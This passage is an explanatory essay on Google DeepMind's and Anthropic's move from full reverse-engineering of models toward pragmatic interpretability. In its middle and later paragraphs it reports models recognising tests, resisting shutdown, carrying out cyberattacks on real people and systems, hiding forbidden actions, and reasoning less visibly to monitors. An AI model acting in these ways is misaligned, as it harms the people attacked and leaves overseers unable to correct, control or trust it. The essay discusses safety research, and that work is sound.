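Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards questions that researchers can answer without understanding a model's computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Google DeepMind's turn "from ambitious reverse-engineering to a focus on pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

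One reason is that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. It had spent months making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately without learning what a given improvement was good for. It also lists obstacles to full reverse-engineering. SAE errors show no sign of disappearing, models compensate when researchers remove a part, and there is no sign that networks designed to be readable will become efficient enough for leading models. Current models also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the algorithm is much larger than the computation that predicts one token.

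The other, more positive reason is that models now do things safety researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognising tests and resisting shutdown, so there is more to study directly.

The team writes of its former goal, "We can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment", and describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several. But Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

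In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who demand practical results within ten years may never make such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team partly accepts the objection and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but thinks too many are doing so already.

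Anthropic's statement came a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term agenda of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's first reasons concern urgency. Developers rely heavily on reading what models write, and that writing may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know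 what the model was thinking in such cases and what in its situation led it to act that way.

These are reasons to want answers soon, and they would apply even if full reverse-engineering were certain to succeed in twenty years. The two statements are good evidence that people with unusual access to leading models don't expect anyone to find a complete program in time to help with the models they are building now. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could ever find one. Other researchers are still looking. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 people work on it full time. Cammarata, who thinks the field gave up on neurons too early, expects AI agents to run the necessary experiments on a scale people never could.
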